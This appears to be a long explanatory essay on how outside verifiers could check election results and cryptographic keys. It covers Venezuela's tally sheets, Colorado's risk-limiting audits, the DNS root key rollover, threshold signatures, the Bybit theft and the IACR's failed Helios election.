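The codes on a tally sheet protect it against outsiders more than against the government. To forge a full set, an outsider would need the right paper, signatures and machine codes for thousands of stations. The electoral council controls the machines and the paper, so it could perhaps have printed a convincing false set, but its opponents already had the originals. Once rival parties hold copies of the same sheet, nobody can change one copy without it visibly conflicting with the others, and a copy made before the national total is known cannot have been tailored to fit that total.

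The witnesses' copies also guard against false figures from the opposition. Maduro's party had witnesses at the polling stations too, with the same right to copies. If the opposition had invented its figures, those witnesses could have shown different sheets from the same machines. Neither the party nor the council has done so. People also filmed poll workers reading out results on election night, and Venezuelan fact-checkers found that the numbers in the videos matched the sheets published later.

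The weakness in the opposition's evidence was that it arrived late. In *Information Asymmetries and Outside Options on Election Day*, Morales-Arilla and Partipilo Cornielles (2026) reconstructed the night in five-minute steps, using the times when each tally sheet was printed by the machine and scanned by the opposition. They estimate that the government could tell from the incoming results before 7 p.m. that Maduro had almost certainly lost, and that by 8 p.m. too few votes remained for him to win. At midnight the opposition had collected only about a quarter of the sheets, so as far as it could show, Maduro could still have won with about 60% of the votes on the rest. The council announced his victory soon afterwards. They argue that this head start makes fraud more attractive, because opponents who cannot yet prove they won will protest more cautiously.

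A parallel count can shorten the delay by using a sample. Observers choose polling stations that represent the country, collect the results posted or printed there, and project the national vote with a margin of error. AltaVista, a civil society project, did this in Venezuela and registered its method in advance so nobody could accuse it of adjusting the sample to suit the outcome. But people still had to scan paper sheets, and by midnight AltaVista had only 352, about 35% of those it eventually used. It published its projection on the afternoon of 30 July, two days after an enforcer relying on the first official announcement would have acted.

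### What to deposit before the result

To use tally sheets after the vote, the enforcer would first need a list of polling stations with the number of registered voters at each. The Carter Center could calculate its worst case because the council had given the parties such a list before election day. The enforcer would also need, before the vote, the public key for each machine's digital signature. Observers could see that the sheets had signatures, but a program with the keys could check all 30,000 within seconds. Each party's witnesses should register their own keys too, so that the enforcer can tell whose copy it has received.

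On the night of the vote, witnesses should send the tally sheets to the enforcer as the machines print them. A scan that arrives two days later may be genuine, but the enforcer cannot tell from the file alone when it was made. If the government cuts the telephone lines, witnesses will have to deliver paper copies later, so the enforcer should also wait several days before accepting any national total.

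Even a complete set of tally sheets would show how people voted but not whether they had been pressured. Outside some Venezuelan polling stations, Maduro's party ran checkpoints known as "red points", where party workers wrote down who had voted. The Carter Center associates them with social control and harassment. That pressure favoured Maduro, who lost according to the tally sheets, so it cannot explain González's lead, although it may have reduced it. In Russia the reported pressure favoured the winning side. Accurate tally sheets from every Russian station would have exposed ballot stuffing but not employers who sent their workers to vote. To detect that pressure, the enforcer would need complaints, interviews and surveys from people who could speak without their employer finding out.

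The enforcer should not require every sheet, or a party could block a genuine amendment by withholding a few. It could instead apply the Carter Center's worst case and assign all the voters from the missing sheets to the losing side. This method can confirm a lopsided result even when many sheets are missing, but a close result requires an almost complete set. Maduro won his first presidential election in 2013 by about 224,000 out of 15 million votes. With a fifth of the sheets missing, the enforcer could not have confirmed that result, although a hand count of all the ballot boxes later did.

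## Checking a paper vote: Colorado's risk-limiting audits

Venezuela's opposition could contradict the official result because its witnesses held copies of the totals the voting machines had printed. But if a machine miscounts, every copy of its total is wrong too, and someone has to check the ballots themselves. Colorado does this after every statewide election with a risk-limiting audit, a hand check of randomly drawn paper ballots that has a fixed maximum chance of leaving a wrong outcome uncorrected. The sample can be very small. In November 2025, Larimer County officials checked 208 of 191,186 ballot cards, according to the Colorado Secretary of State's *Larimer County Audit Report* (2025).

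### Evidence that does not depend on software

In 2006 the cryptographer Ronald Rivest and John Wack of NIST proposed a requirement for voting systems that they called software independence. A system meets it if an undetected change or error in its software cannot cause an undetectable change in the outcome. People must be able to discover a wrong result without relying on the software. A touchscreen machine that keeps only an electronic total fails, because the software wrote the only record. A scanner that reads paper ballots passes if officials keep the ballots. Some encrypted voting systems pass by using mathematical proofs instead.

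Paper ballots are useful as evidence only if someone examines them. In *Evidence-Based Elections* (2012), the statistician Philip Stark and the computer scientist David Wagner argued that officials should produce convincing evidence that the reported winners really won, and that approving the machines in advance is not enough. Officials first need a paper record that voters could check, then a "compliance audit" to establish that the record is complete and intact, and then a risk-limiting audit of the outcome. Andrew Appel and Stark stressed this order in 2020, because an audit can't show what voters chose if the paper doesn't record their choices.

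A second machine count is weaker evidence than a hand check. After the 2022 Republican primary for Colorado's Secretary of State, counties tested their scanners and rescanned all the ballots. Common Cause's *Colorado Primary Election Results Reaffirmed in Recount* reported that the totals changed by only a handful of votes. But a software fault that made the scanners misread ballots in the first count would probably cause the same errors in the second.

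### From sealed boxes to random draw

A Colorado audit begins at least 32 days before election day, when the Secretary of State publishes the risk limit, the maximum chance that the audit will miss a wrong outcome. For the type of audit most counties use, the Colorado Secretary of State's *Election Rules* (2024) cap this limit at 5% for statewide contests and 10% for countywide ones. The state chose 3% for the elections of November 2024 and November 2025 and for the June 2026 primary.

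As the scanners count the cards, staff store them in numbered batches in sealed containers and log each seal's number. For each card, the scanner saves a cast vote record, an electronic note of how it read the card. In the Democracy Suite voting system, each card also has a printed number that identifies the scanner, the batch and the card's position in the batch. Card 110-214-123, for example, is the 123rd card in batch 214 from scanner 110.

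Each county then prepares a ballot manifest, a spreadsheet that shows how many cards the county has and how it has stored them. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *November 5, 2024, Risk-Limiting Audit Report* explains that this lets auditors find any batch they need. Staff should build the manifest from their own counts, because a manifest from the voting software would omit any cards the software had lost.

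Before the random draw, the county must upload the manifest and the cast vote records, with a hash of each file so that any later edit can be detected. If the upload came after the draw, a dishonest official could see which cards the auditors would examine and correct the records for those cards alone.

For the same reason, nobody should be able to predict the draw. The state holds a public meeting on the 13th day after a general election to produce a random number called the seed, according to the Colorado Secretary of State's *Notice of Public Meeting to Establish the Risk Limiting Audit Random Seed* (2024). Officials roll ten-sided dice to get its 20 digits. The Colorado Secretary of State's *Colorado Begins Post-Election Audit of 2025 Coordinated Election* (2025) gives the seed for that election as 54023377576816319259. The audit software, whose code is public, hashes the seed with a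 counter (1, 2, 3 and so on) and converts each digest into the position of a card. Anyone who runs it with the same seed and manifest gets the same list.

An audit board then checks the seals, fetches the cards and enters the votes it sees on them. Gigafact's *Are Colorado election audits run solely by Democrats?* (2026) describes a board of one Democrat and one Republican, whom the local party chairs nominate. Boulder County's *Official results for 2026 statewide primary election posted* (2026) says the county used three members from each party in July 2026.

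If the sample does not meet the risk limit, the board draws more cards. Verified Voting says the audit continues until it meets the limit or becomes a full hand count, and officials cannot finalise the result before then. In practice the delay is short. Yellow Scene Magazine's *Statewide Bipartisan Post-Election Audit Complete* (2026) reports that, for the June 2026 primary, the state generated the seed on Monday 13 July and finished the audit on Wednesday.

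### When can the auditors stop?

The simplest method is ballot polling, which needs only the paper and the reported result. Mark Lindeman, Stark and Vincent Yates published the usual test in 2012. In a two-way contest it works as follows:

1. Start with the number 1.
2. Draw a ballot at random. If it is for the reported winner, multiply the number by twice the winner's reported share. If it is for the loser, multiply by twice the loser's reported share.
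3. Stop when the number reaches 1 divided by the risk limit, which is 20 for a limit of 5%. Otherwise draw again, or count everything by hand.

Suppose officials report a result of 55% to 45%. Each ballot for the reported winner multiplies the number by 1.1, and each ballot for the loser multiplies it by 0.9. If the first 600 ballots split as reported, 330 to 270, the number is 1.1³³⁰ × 0.9²⁷⁰, or about 20.2, and the audit can stop. If the vote was really a tie and the ballots split 300 to 300, the number is about 0.05.

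Stopping the audit only when the running number reaches 20 gives a wrong outcome at most a 5% chance of passing, even if the auditors check the number after every ballot. In a tie, half the ballots multiply the number by 1.1 and half by 0.9, so on average it stays the same. If the reported loser really won, it shrinks on average. The number is therefore like the money of a gambler whose game is fair or tilted against her. A gambler who starts a fair game with one dollar and cannot go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 dollars, however long she plays. If her chance were higher, she could quit at 20 dollars and average more than the dollar she started with, so the game would not be fair.

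The probability that an outcome which passes the audit is right depends partly on how likely it was to be wrong beforehand. The audit does not measure that, so passing does not mean the outcome is 95% likely to be right.

The average length of an audit can be estimated from the logarithm of the running number, which has to rise from 0 to about 3 for the number to reach 20. If the reported result of 55% to 45% is accurate, each ballot adds an average of 0.55 × ln 1.1 + 0.45 × ln 0.9, or about 0.005, to the logarithm, so the audit needs about 600 ballots. For a result of 50.5% to 49.5%, a margin one-tenth as wide, the average gain is only 0.00005, so the audit needs about 60,000 ballots, a hundred times as many.

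### Comparing each card with its record

Colorado's rules allow ballot polling only in counties whose voting systems cannot export cast vote records. Other counties must do a comparison audit, in which the board reads each sampled card and compares its reading with the scanner's record of that card. A comparison audit needs far fewer cards. In a close election, many of the ballots drawn in a ballot polling audit will be for the loser even if the count is correct, so it takes a large sample to distinguish 51% from 50%. Mismatches between cards and their records should be rare however close the election is, so even a small sample with no mismatches is strong evidence for the reported outcome.

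Larimer's 2025 audit, for example, checked a local measure, Ballot Issue 1A, that voters had rejected by 68,936 to 62,077, a lead of 6,859. One wrong record can inflate that lead by at most two votes, by showing a "no" where the voter marked "yes". If the measure really passed, at least 3,430 of the county's 191,186 records, or about 1.8%, must have been wrong. The chance that 208 random draws would miss all of them is 0.982²⁰⁸, or about 2.3%, which is below the 3% limit. The board found no mismatches. Ballot polling would have needed roughly 3,800 cards on average.

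| Reported margin | Ballot polling (average) | Comparison with no mismatches |
|---|---|---|
| **10 points** | about 600 ballots | about 60 |
| **1 point** | about 60,000 ballots | about 600 |

The table assumes a 5% limit and a valid vote on every ballot. Mismatches make a comparison audit longer. One card in Larimer that the scanner recorded as "no" and the board read as "yes" would have added about 190 cards to the sample, by the formula in Lindeman and Stark's *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* (2012). If the board cannot find a card, the safe course is to count it as the worst possible mismatch, much as the Carter Center assigned every voter from Venezuela's missing tally sheets to Maduro.

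### Nine years of audits

Colorado enacted its requirement for risk-limiting audits in 2009 and ran its first audit after the November 2017 election, according to Mueller's *Colorado completes November 7 election audit*. The latest audit covered the November 2026 election. Nearly 95% of voters in that election used mail ballots, according to Brown's *Colorado certifies November election results; nearly 2.74 million ballots cast* (2026). The state announced on 19 November that the audit had confirmed the results. No audit since 2017 has found a discrepancy caused by equipment that was not working as designed, according to The Denver Focal's *Colorado's Post-Election Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results, Secretary of State Says* (2026).

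In the June 2026 primary, Adams County examined 191 of 95,537 cards in one round and found no mismatches (Adams County, 2026). In November 2024, Larimer County examined 131 of 458,224 cards. The Colorado Secretary of State's *Larimer County Audit Report* (2024) lists all 131 and records one mismatch, on card 110-214-123, in a contest the audit was not targeting.

The category "not working as designed" is narrower than it may seem. The Colorado Secretary of State's *2024 General Election Risk-limiting Audit Discrepancy Report* attributes most kinds of mismatch to people. Voters marked ballots unclearly, election judges misjudged them, and audit boards fetched the wrong card or typed the wrong choice. But in some cases the system counted a choice that the voter had tried to correct, which staff classify as a system "limitation". Staff work from images of the cards and describe their explanations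 as "not definitive". The risk calculation doesn't depend on these explanations, because it uses the mismatches themselves.

Other states have adopted the method. Texas began its first mandatory audit in November 2026, and its officials count 16 states that already use the method, according to *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep* (Radcliffe, 2026).

### Auditing an amendment

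Colorado applies the risk limit only to the contests it selects as targets, so a successful audit may not have audited every question on the ballot. The Colorado Secretary of State (2024) announced that the 2024 targets included "every statewide race", but this evidently meant races for office. Larimer's targets were the presidency, a university regent and the county clerk, although a proposed constitutional amendment on school choice, Amendment 80, was on the same ballot. Boards also enter the votes in other contests on the cards they draw, which gives some evidence about an amendment but no guaranteed limit on the risk. The 2025 targets included a statewide measure, Proposition MM, but it changed a statute, not the constitution.

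Voters decided seven amendments in November 2026 and approved Amendment 87, which replaces the state's flat income tax with a graduated one. Its supporters declared victory when it led by 36,000 votes with 90% of the ballots counted, according to The Denver Focal's *Amendment 87 Backers Declare Victory* (2026). Confirming a lead of that size among 2.74 million single-card ballots at a 3% risk limit would take about 530 matching cards, or about 40,000 ballots by ballot polling. An enforcer would have to check that Amendment 87 was on the November audit's list of targets before treating the audit as evidence for it.

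The enforcer would also have to check that the audit tested the right threshold. Colorado requires 55% for amendments that add to its constitution but a simple majority for those that only repeal part of it. Amendment 85, which sought plainer ballot language, won 51.15% of the vote and failed, according to The Denver Focal's *Colorado Certifies 2026 Election* (2026). If an audit had correctly confirmed that more people voted yes than no, an enforcer that treated this as approval would have been wrong.

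The ballot polling test can be adapted to a 55% rule. Under a simple majority rule, the auditor multiplies by twice a share, which is the same as dividing the share by one-half, the point at which the result changes. Under a 55% rule, the auditor instead divides the yes share by 0.55 and the no share by 0.45. To confirm that Amendment 85 failed, the auditor would multiply the number by 0.93 for each yes ballot and by about 1.09 for each no ballot, and would need about 1,000 ballots on average at a 5% risk limit. Confirming that the amendment won more yes votes than no votes would take about 11,000, because its yes share of 51.15% is much closer to 50% than to 55%.

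### What the paper can't show

Colorado law defines an "incorrect outcome" as one that a full recount would contradict, according to FindLaw's *Colorado Revised Statutes Title 1. Elections § 1-7-515*. The audit therefore cannot detect any fault that a recount would miss.

The most serious threat to the audit is tampering with the paper itself. If someone swaps a batch of ballots before scanning, the scanner records the false votes accurately and the audit finds nothing wrong. Swapping them after scanning can be worse, because enough mismatches between the paper and the scanner's record lead to a full hand count of the false ballots, which would then overturn a correct machine count. This is why Stark and Wagner want a compliance audit before anybody relies on the sample, to check the seals and logs and compare the number of cards with the number of people who voted.

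Machines that mark the ballot for the voter cause a different problem, because the printout is good evidence only if voters read it. Matthew Bernhard and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this in *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?* (2020), a mock election in which the machines changed one choice on every printed ballot. Without prompting, only 6.6% of participants told a poll worker that something was wrong. A voter who complains also cannot prove that she didn't press the wrong name. These problems matter less in Colorado, because people who vote by mail normally mark their ballots by hand.

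An audit also cannot show who cast a ballot. Once staff have checked the signature on an envelope and removed the ballot, nothing on the ballot connects it to a voter. If staff accepted envelopes from ineligible people or rejected valid ones, the audit would not detect it, because the ballots would still match the machine records.

Earlier steps in the amendment procedure can go wrong too. Colorado Pols' *Even More Right-Wing Petition Fraud* (2026) quotes a Denver Post report that prosecutors have charged two people with forging signatures on petitions that put Amendment 80 on the ballot. The amendment failed, but if it had passed, even a perfect audit of the vote would not have shown whether the petition was valid.

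The audit also doesn't show that voters consented freely. If a husband or employer watches a voter fill in her ballot at home, the ballot is still genuine, and an audit would count it correctly. A polling booth would give her some privacy, but when she votes by mail she has only the privacy she has at home. The Russian factory manager who ordered his workers to vote yes could have enforced that order more easily with mail ballots, by asking to see each one before it went into the envelope.

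### What an enforcer could recompute

For its 2025 audit, the Colorado Secretary of State published the risk limit, the target contests, every county's manifest, hashes of the manifests and machine records, a video of the dice, the data from two rounds, and the software. From these an enforcer could repeat much of the work in seconds:

- It could hash each manifest and compare the result with the published hash.
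- It could run the draw again from the seed and confirm that the boards examined the cards they were supposed to.
- It could compare the boards' readings with the machine's entries, recalculate the margin and the risk, and confirm that the audit was entitled to stop.

The enforcer could not add up the votes card by card, because the state's list includes only hashes of the full machine records. Publishing those records can reveal how people voted. If only one person in a precinct received a particular combination of contests, her record can be identified as hers. But if a county deletes her record before publication, the file no longer matches its hash. The enforcer could receive the complete files in confidence, or rely on rival parties to check them.

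An automated enforcer would still have to trust that the dice in the video were fair, that the manifest listed every card, that officials had guarded the containers, and that the audit board reported what it saw. Members of each board sign the county's report by hand, and the state publishes a scan. A scanned signature is easy to copy, so the enforcer should ask the Democratic and Republican members to sign the data digitally with separate keys. It also needs to receive the hashes before the dice are rolled.

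These files would help most when officials disagree. The Denver Focal reported that county boards had unanimously approved the November 2026 results. But a few days later, Hausmann (2026), in *Local Colorado officials won’t certify midterms, showing denialism’s hold on GOP*, reported that some local Republicans had refused to certify them, though they admitted having no proof of vulnerabilities. The state certified the election anyway. Those officials could block an amendment if an enforcer required every local signature, whereas an enforcer that could recompute the audit could ask them which card, seal or record they disputed.

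## Replacing the internet's root key: ceremonies, shared keys and automatic acceptance

An enforcer that checks signatures, whether from Colorado's audit boards or from a certifying officer, ultimately relies on one public key, its trust anchor. When that key has to be replaced, the enforcer has nothing more basic to check the new one against. Computers across the internet have replaced such a key twice, switching to a new root key for the domain name system on 11 October 2018 and again on 11 October 2026. Most had already accepted the new key automatically.

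### The key at the top

The domain name system (DNS) translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. To look up that name, a resolver, usually a machine at an internet provider, asks the root servers where to find .org's servers, then asks those where to find example.org's. A forged answer could send a bank's customers to a thief's website, so many resolvers check digital signatures using DNSSEC, an extension that has covered the root since 2010. The operator of each level signs its own data and vouches for the key of the level below. The root has no level above it, so resolvers have to store its key in advance.

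ICANN, the non-profit body that coordinates internet names, looks after this key through IANA, which runs the internet's central registries. The root key regularly signs a second set of keys, which the company Verisign uses for three months at a time to sign the root's everyday data. The root key can therefore stay offline except for about four ceremonies a year. ICANN keeps it in safes at two sites on opposite coasts of the United States (Salgado, 2026, *Rotación 2026 de la llave raíz del DNS*). The safes contain hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that sign data without revealing the private key.

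### An afternoon in El Segundo

No single person can use the key. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven "Crypto Officers" to activate a module, and they must come from separate organisations with no ties to ICANN or Verisign. Their smartcards stay in deposit boxes at the site. Schlyter and Lamb's *Root Zone DNSSEC KSK Ceremonies Guide* (2010) explains that each box needs two keys. The officer brings one, and the Ceremony Administrator, an ICANN employee, keeps the other. Other staff control the safes, and internal and external witnesses watch the ceremony.

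A typical ceremony runs as follows:

1. Two controllers each open one safe. One safe contains the modules and the other the deposit boxes. Participants compare the serial numbers on the tamper-evident bags with the record of the last ceremony.
2. The administrator starts a laptop that has no hard disk, using a published operating system whose hash anyone can check.
3. Three officers' smartcards activate a module.
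4. A Verisign representative reads out the hash of the file containing the new keys, and the people in the room compare it with the hash on the screen.
5. The module signs the keys, and staff seal everything in new bags.

IANA publishes the script in advance, broadcasts the ceremony and later posts a copy of the script with notes on what happened. For the ceremony of 12 August 2026, IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) also provides footage from three audit cameras, the operating system and the signing logs. The logs list signatures for going ahead with October's key change and others for backing out of it, which the operators could then do without gathering the officers again. IANA (2026) reports that the root key system has passed sixteen consecutive audits without an exception.

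All this is good evidence that the people in the room followed the script, but weaker evidence of independent control when the officers cannot be there. During the pandemic, some officers mailed their deposit-box keys to ICANN, whose staff opened the boxes while the officers watched by video. The ceremony still used the required number of keys, but ICANN held all of them.

### Thirty days in view

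A resolver can adopt a new root key automatically under RFC 5011, an internet standard published in 2007. The resolver regularly downloads the root's list of public keys and checks the list's signature with a key it already trusts. If the list contains an unfamiliar root key, the resolver starts a timer. The wait is 30 days, or longer if the list stays valid for longer (rule quoted in *Rolling the Root Key*, Huston, 2026). If a later signed list omits the new key, the resolver discards the key and must restart the wait if it reappears. Otherwise, the resolver adds the key to its trust anchors when the wait ends. To retire the old key, IANA publishes it with a "revoke" mark and a signature from that same key, and resolvers stop trusting it at once.

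A forger without the old key fails at the first check, however long he waits. The delay protects against someone who briefly gets hold of the old key, such as a dishonest insider. He can sign a list that includes his own key, but any resolver still in touch with the real root servers will soon receive a list without that key and reset the timer. The delay also gives IANA a contest window of a month in which to notice the false list and revoke the stolen key.

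The rule cannot stop a thief who has the old key and also controls a resolver's connection, as a national telecoms company might. He can show the resolver his own list for 30 days, then revoke the genuine key, so the resolver will treat the real root as a forgery. He can also use the stolen key to sign false addresses immediately. The rule also doesn't protect against a government that forces ICANN to sign, because the resolver checks only whether the new key was signed with the old one.

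If the key is lost, nobody can use it to sign a successor, so administrators have to install the new key another way. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) has separate plans for a stolen key and a lost one.

A spare key helps with both. IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* describes a plan to replace the key about every three years and to publish each successor about two years before its first use. If the current key has to be replaced early during that time, most resolvers will already trust the next one. However, both keys are kept in the same two buildings, so a single burglary could compromise both.

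### The first replacement, a year late

ICANN and Verisign had planned the first replacement for October 2017. Shortly before then, they began to receive signals from resolvers through a new feature that listed the keys each resolver trusted. Wessels and Arends (2026), in *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*, recall that the signals were confusing. Some resolvers reported keys that the root had never used, and others seemed to have the new key one day and only the old one the next, perhaps because several machines shared an address. ICANN and Verisign postponed the replacement for a year and used the time to contact software developers who had not added the new key and network operators who were not yet using it.

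The switch in October 2018 caused only a few disruptions. ICANN had planned to switch again within about three years, but the pandemic interrupted the ceremonies. ICANN generated a new key in 2023, then abandoned it because the manufacturer was ending support for the modules that held it. The key now in use dates from April 2024. By then, ICANN had bought modules from a different company.

### October 2026

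IANA added the 2024 key to the root's list on 11 January 2025. Thirty days later, the share of reporting resolvers that trusted the key rose sharply, as expected under the standard. Wessels and Arends put that share above 95% after about 500 days.

Huston, writing for APNIC, the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, got a very different result by measuring users instead of resolvers. APNIC places online advertisements that make a user's browser look up specially named test addresses. Resolvers that support the test return either an answer or an error, depending on which keys they trust. In April 2026, fewer than 20% of users behind signature-checking resolvers appeared to have one that trusted the new key. When Huston added a test to improve the signal, the figure fell from 17% to 12%, while results for 7% clearly indicated that the key was missing.

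He thought these results improbable and suspected the method. An error message makes a computer try another resolver, so one user's answers may come from several machines. The switch in October suggests that he was right, because if even the 7% had been accurate, millions of people would probably have lost much of the internet.

ICANN announced on 15 October that the change had gone as planned and that it was assessing reports of some affected systems, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026). Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* found no major outages but described two complaints from user forums. One administrator reported that mail servers running older versions of the Ubuntu operating system could no longer look up signed domains, so emails were stuck. The owner of an ASUS router wrote that its software had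 only the old key and that lookups failed whenever signature checking was on.

If the owner was right, the router was making a false rejection because it had missed a legitimate change to its trust anchor, even though its rule for checking signatures was correct. An enforcer that had been off for those 21 months could make the same error.

Some resolvers also keep trusting old keys. About 3.5% of reporting resolvers still trust the 2010 key, which IANA revoked in 2019. This may be because old software packages keep reinstalling it. IANA plans to revoke the 2017 key on 11 January 2027 and remove it from the root's list on 22 March. It is scheduled to delete the private key on 29 April and create the next key the following day, according to its *Key Signing Ceremonies*.

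Resolvers can also learn of new keys through software updates, which do not have to follow the 30-day rule, so whoever controls the updates can install a trust anchor overnight. This is useful if the old key is lost, but an enforcer that accepts new keys this way is only as safe as its software supplier.

### Dividing a secret

The three-of-seven rule controls access to a module that contains the whole root key. A threshold scheme divides the key itself among n holders, so that any k of them can use it but fewer cannot. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the classic method in 1979. When any two of three holders suffice, his method relies on the fact that it takes two points to determine a straight line.

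Suppose the secret is 5, and each result is replaced by its remainder after division by 11. The dealer picks a random slope, say 4, and draws the line 5 + 4x. Anna gets the value at x = 1, which is 9. Ben gets the value at x = 2, which is 13 and leaves a remainder of 2. Carla gets the value at x = 3, which is 17 and leaves a remainder of 6. The secret is the value at x = 0, which nobody receives.

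Anna and Ben can recover the secret by doubling her share and subtracting his. This gives 18 − 2 = 16, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 11. Anna learns nothing about the secret from her share alone, because it fits a secret of 0 with a slope of 9, a secret of 1 with a slope of 8, and so on through all eleven possibilities. A scheme that needs three holders uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine.

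With Shamir's method, the holders must combine their shares on one computer to use the key, and whoever controls that computer can copy the key. Threshold signatures avoid this risk. In FROST, which Chelsea Komlo and Ian Goldberg proposed in 2020, each holder computes part of a signature and nobody assembles the key.

With the same numbers, Anna's part of the secret is 18, which leaves 7 when divided by 11, and Ben's is −2, which leaves 9. Each picks a random number to use only once, 5 for Anna and 8 for Ben, and they exchange commitments that fix these numbers without revealing them. Hashing the message with the commitments gives, say, 3. Anna computes 5 + 3 × 7 = 26 and sends the remainder, 4. Ben computes 8 + 3 × 9 = 35 and sends 2. The total is 6. Someone with the whole key, 5, and the combined random number, 13, would have computed 13 + 3 × 5 = 28, which also leaves 6. FROST adds protection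 against holders who try to cheat, and uses numbers about 77 digits long.

The enforcer checks the combined signature with one public key, as if one person had signed, so the signature does not show which holders took part. That protects them from retaliation, but nobody can hold them to account from the signature alone. Separate signatures would identify the holders who signed, making them accountable but exposing them to retaliation.

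### How many holders?

If each of three holders has a 2% chance of losing her share, a scheme that needs all three shares has a 1 − 0.98³, or 5.9%, chance of failing, which is worse than giving the whole key to one person. If any two shares suffice, the scheme fails only when at least two holders lose theirs, which has a probability of 3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³, or about 0.12%. A 2025 election among cryptographers failed because it needed all three trustees' keys and one trustee had lost his.

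Theft, however, is more likely when two shares are enough than when all three are needed. If each share has a 2% chance of being stolen, a thief gets all three 0.0008% of the time and at least two 0.12% of the time.

| Scheme | Too few shares left to sign | Thief has enough to sign |
|---|---|---|
| **3-of-3** | 5.9% | 0.0008% |
| **2-of-3** | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| **3-of-7** | 0.0000065% | 0.026% |
| **5-of-7** | 0.026% | 0.0000065% |

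Lost shares can make an enforcer reject an amendment that the legislature passed, because nobody is able to sign it, and stolen shares can make it accept one that the legislature never passed. Raising the threshold from three of seven shares to five reduces the risk from theft but increases the risk from loss. Adding holders can reduce both.

These figures assume that a misfortune to one holder doesn't change the chance of a misfortune to another, which is the least realistic part of the calculation. Suppose there is also a 0.5% chance that a single event, such as a police raid or a fault in software all the holders use, exposes every share. The risk of theft is then at least 0.5% under every scheme in the table.

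### What the signers saw

The US military's two-person rule for nuclear weapons forbids anyone from being alone with a weapon and requires each of the two people present to know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In a Minuteman missile launch centre, two officers compare an order with codes from a locked safe, then turn their keys at the same time in switches too far apart for one person to reach both.

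The officers can verify that the order is authentic, but they are not supposed to judge the decision behind it. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training for the job, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the course and later discharged him.

The cryptocurrency exchange Bybit required several authorised people to approve each transfer from the wallet that was later robbed, but it lacked the other half of the rule. On 21 February 2025 thieves stole about $1.5 billion from it, and the FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. The thieves had broken into the computer of a developer at Safe, the company whose website Bybit used to prepare transactions, and changed the site so that it deceived only Bybit. The signers saw a routine transfer between the exchange's own wallets, but they were signing an instruction to replace the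 program that controlled the wallet with one the thieves had written. The thieves could then empty the wallet without any more approvals.

In effect, the signers had approved an amendment that abolished their own power to approve. Nobody had stolen their keys, so the table's figures for theft do not cover this attack. More signers would not have helped if they had all relied on the same website. The devices that held the signers' keys showed the real transaction, but in a form that was hard to read. Bybit's chief executive, who signed last, admitted that he had not checked it fully.

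Unlike Bybit's staff, people signing a constitutional amendment can read what they are signing. Each key holder could get the text from a different source, read it on a device used for nothing else, and compare its hash aloud with the others, as participants in the root key ceremonies do with Verisign's file. If a screen showed a five-year presidential term while the file specified seven years, the hashes would differ.

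The enforcer could then use a valid five-of-seven signature to verify that someone had signed this exact text with at least five shares. It could not distinguish five people using one share each from one person using all five, and, as with a single signature, it could not rule out threats. Choosing holders in several countries would make them harder to threaten together. But the public can judge the holders' independence only if it knows who they are, and a usurper could use the same list of names to find people to threaten.

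## The cryptographers' election of 2025: a verifiable vote that could not be counted

In autumn 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), a society of people who study codes and encryption, held an election for seven of its officers and directors. The same ballot asked members to ratify an amendment to the association's bylaws. Members cast encrypted votes online, using a system designed to let anyone check the count. But nobody could count the votes, because one of the three people who held the keys had lost his key.

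### One key short

Voting ran from 17 October to 16 November on Helios, a free web-based system that the software engineer Ben Adida introduced in 2008. The three members of the election committee acted as trustees, each with a separate key, and Helios needed all three to decrypt the totals. Two trustees supplied their part, but the third, Moti Yung, had irretrievably lost his key, which IACR (2025) called "an honest but unfortunate human mistake". A reader's comment under Schneier (2025), *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, quotes Adida telling the New York Times that managing secret keys is the hardest part even for the world's best cryptographers.

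On 21 November the association voided the election and started another with the same candidates. This time any two of the three keys would be enough. Yung resigned as trustee, and the association's president, Michel Abdalla, took his place.

The second vote closed on 20 December and produced a result. IACR lists Allison Bishop as president for 2026 to 2028 and François-Xavier Standaert as vice president. The treasurer, the secretary and the three directors whose terms were ending kept their posts.

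The same board list is weak evidence of whether the amendment passed. The text put to the vote, IACR's *Bylaws of the International Association For Cryptologic Research* (2025), provided board seats for an editor of the journal *IACR Communications in Cryptology* and a new IT manager. The list includes the editor but no IT manager. The old bylaws already let the board add non-voting members, so the editor's seat doesn't prove ratification. An enforcer would need the yes and no vote totals. IACR (2022) published such totals, with a link to the data for checking them, after members voted 491 to 128 to create that journal.

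The rerun may not have complied with the bylaws, which require the committee to send out election ballots by 31 October and allow at least 30 days for their return. The first vote met both conditions, but the second began three weeks after the deadline and lasted 29 days, or 30 if the first and last days both count. An enforcer that read these rules literally might refuse to recognise the new officers. Treating the second vote as a repair of the first would be more sensible, but the bylaws do not mention reruns. They also require members' approval for any "substantial change to the voting system" but do not specify whether a change from three keys to two is substantial.

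### Three encrypted votes

Helios is an end-to-end verifiable voting system, which means voters can check that their ballots were recorded and anyone can check that the recorded ballots were counted correctly. Its encryption lets people add up votes without decrypting each one. The following example has three voters and one question, with yes as 1 and no as 0. It replaces every result with its remainder after division by 23, so 8 × 9 = 72 becomes 3.

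The three trustees choose secret keys, say 2, 3 and 4. Each publishes 2 raised to the power of her key, which gives 4, 8 and 16. Multiplying these gives 512, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 23, and 6 is the election's public key.

To encrypt a vote, the voter's browser picks a random number and computes two numbers from it. The first is 2 raised to the random number. The second is 6 raised to the same random number, doubled if the vote is yes.

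| Voter | Vote | Random number | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Dina** | yes | 3 | 2³ = 8 | 2 × 6³ = 432, leaves 18 |
| **Emil** | no | 5 | 2⁵ = 32, leaves 9 | 6⁵ = 7,776, leaves 2 |
| **Farah** | yes | 2 | 2² = 4 | 2 × 6² = 72, leaves 3 |

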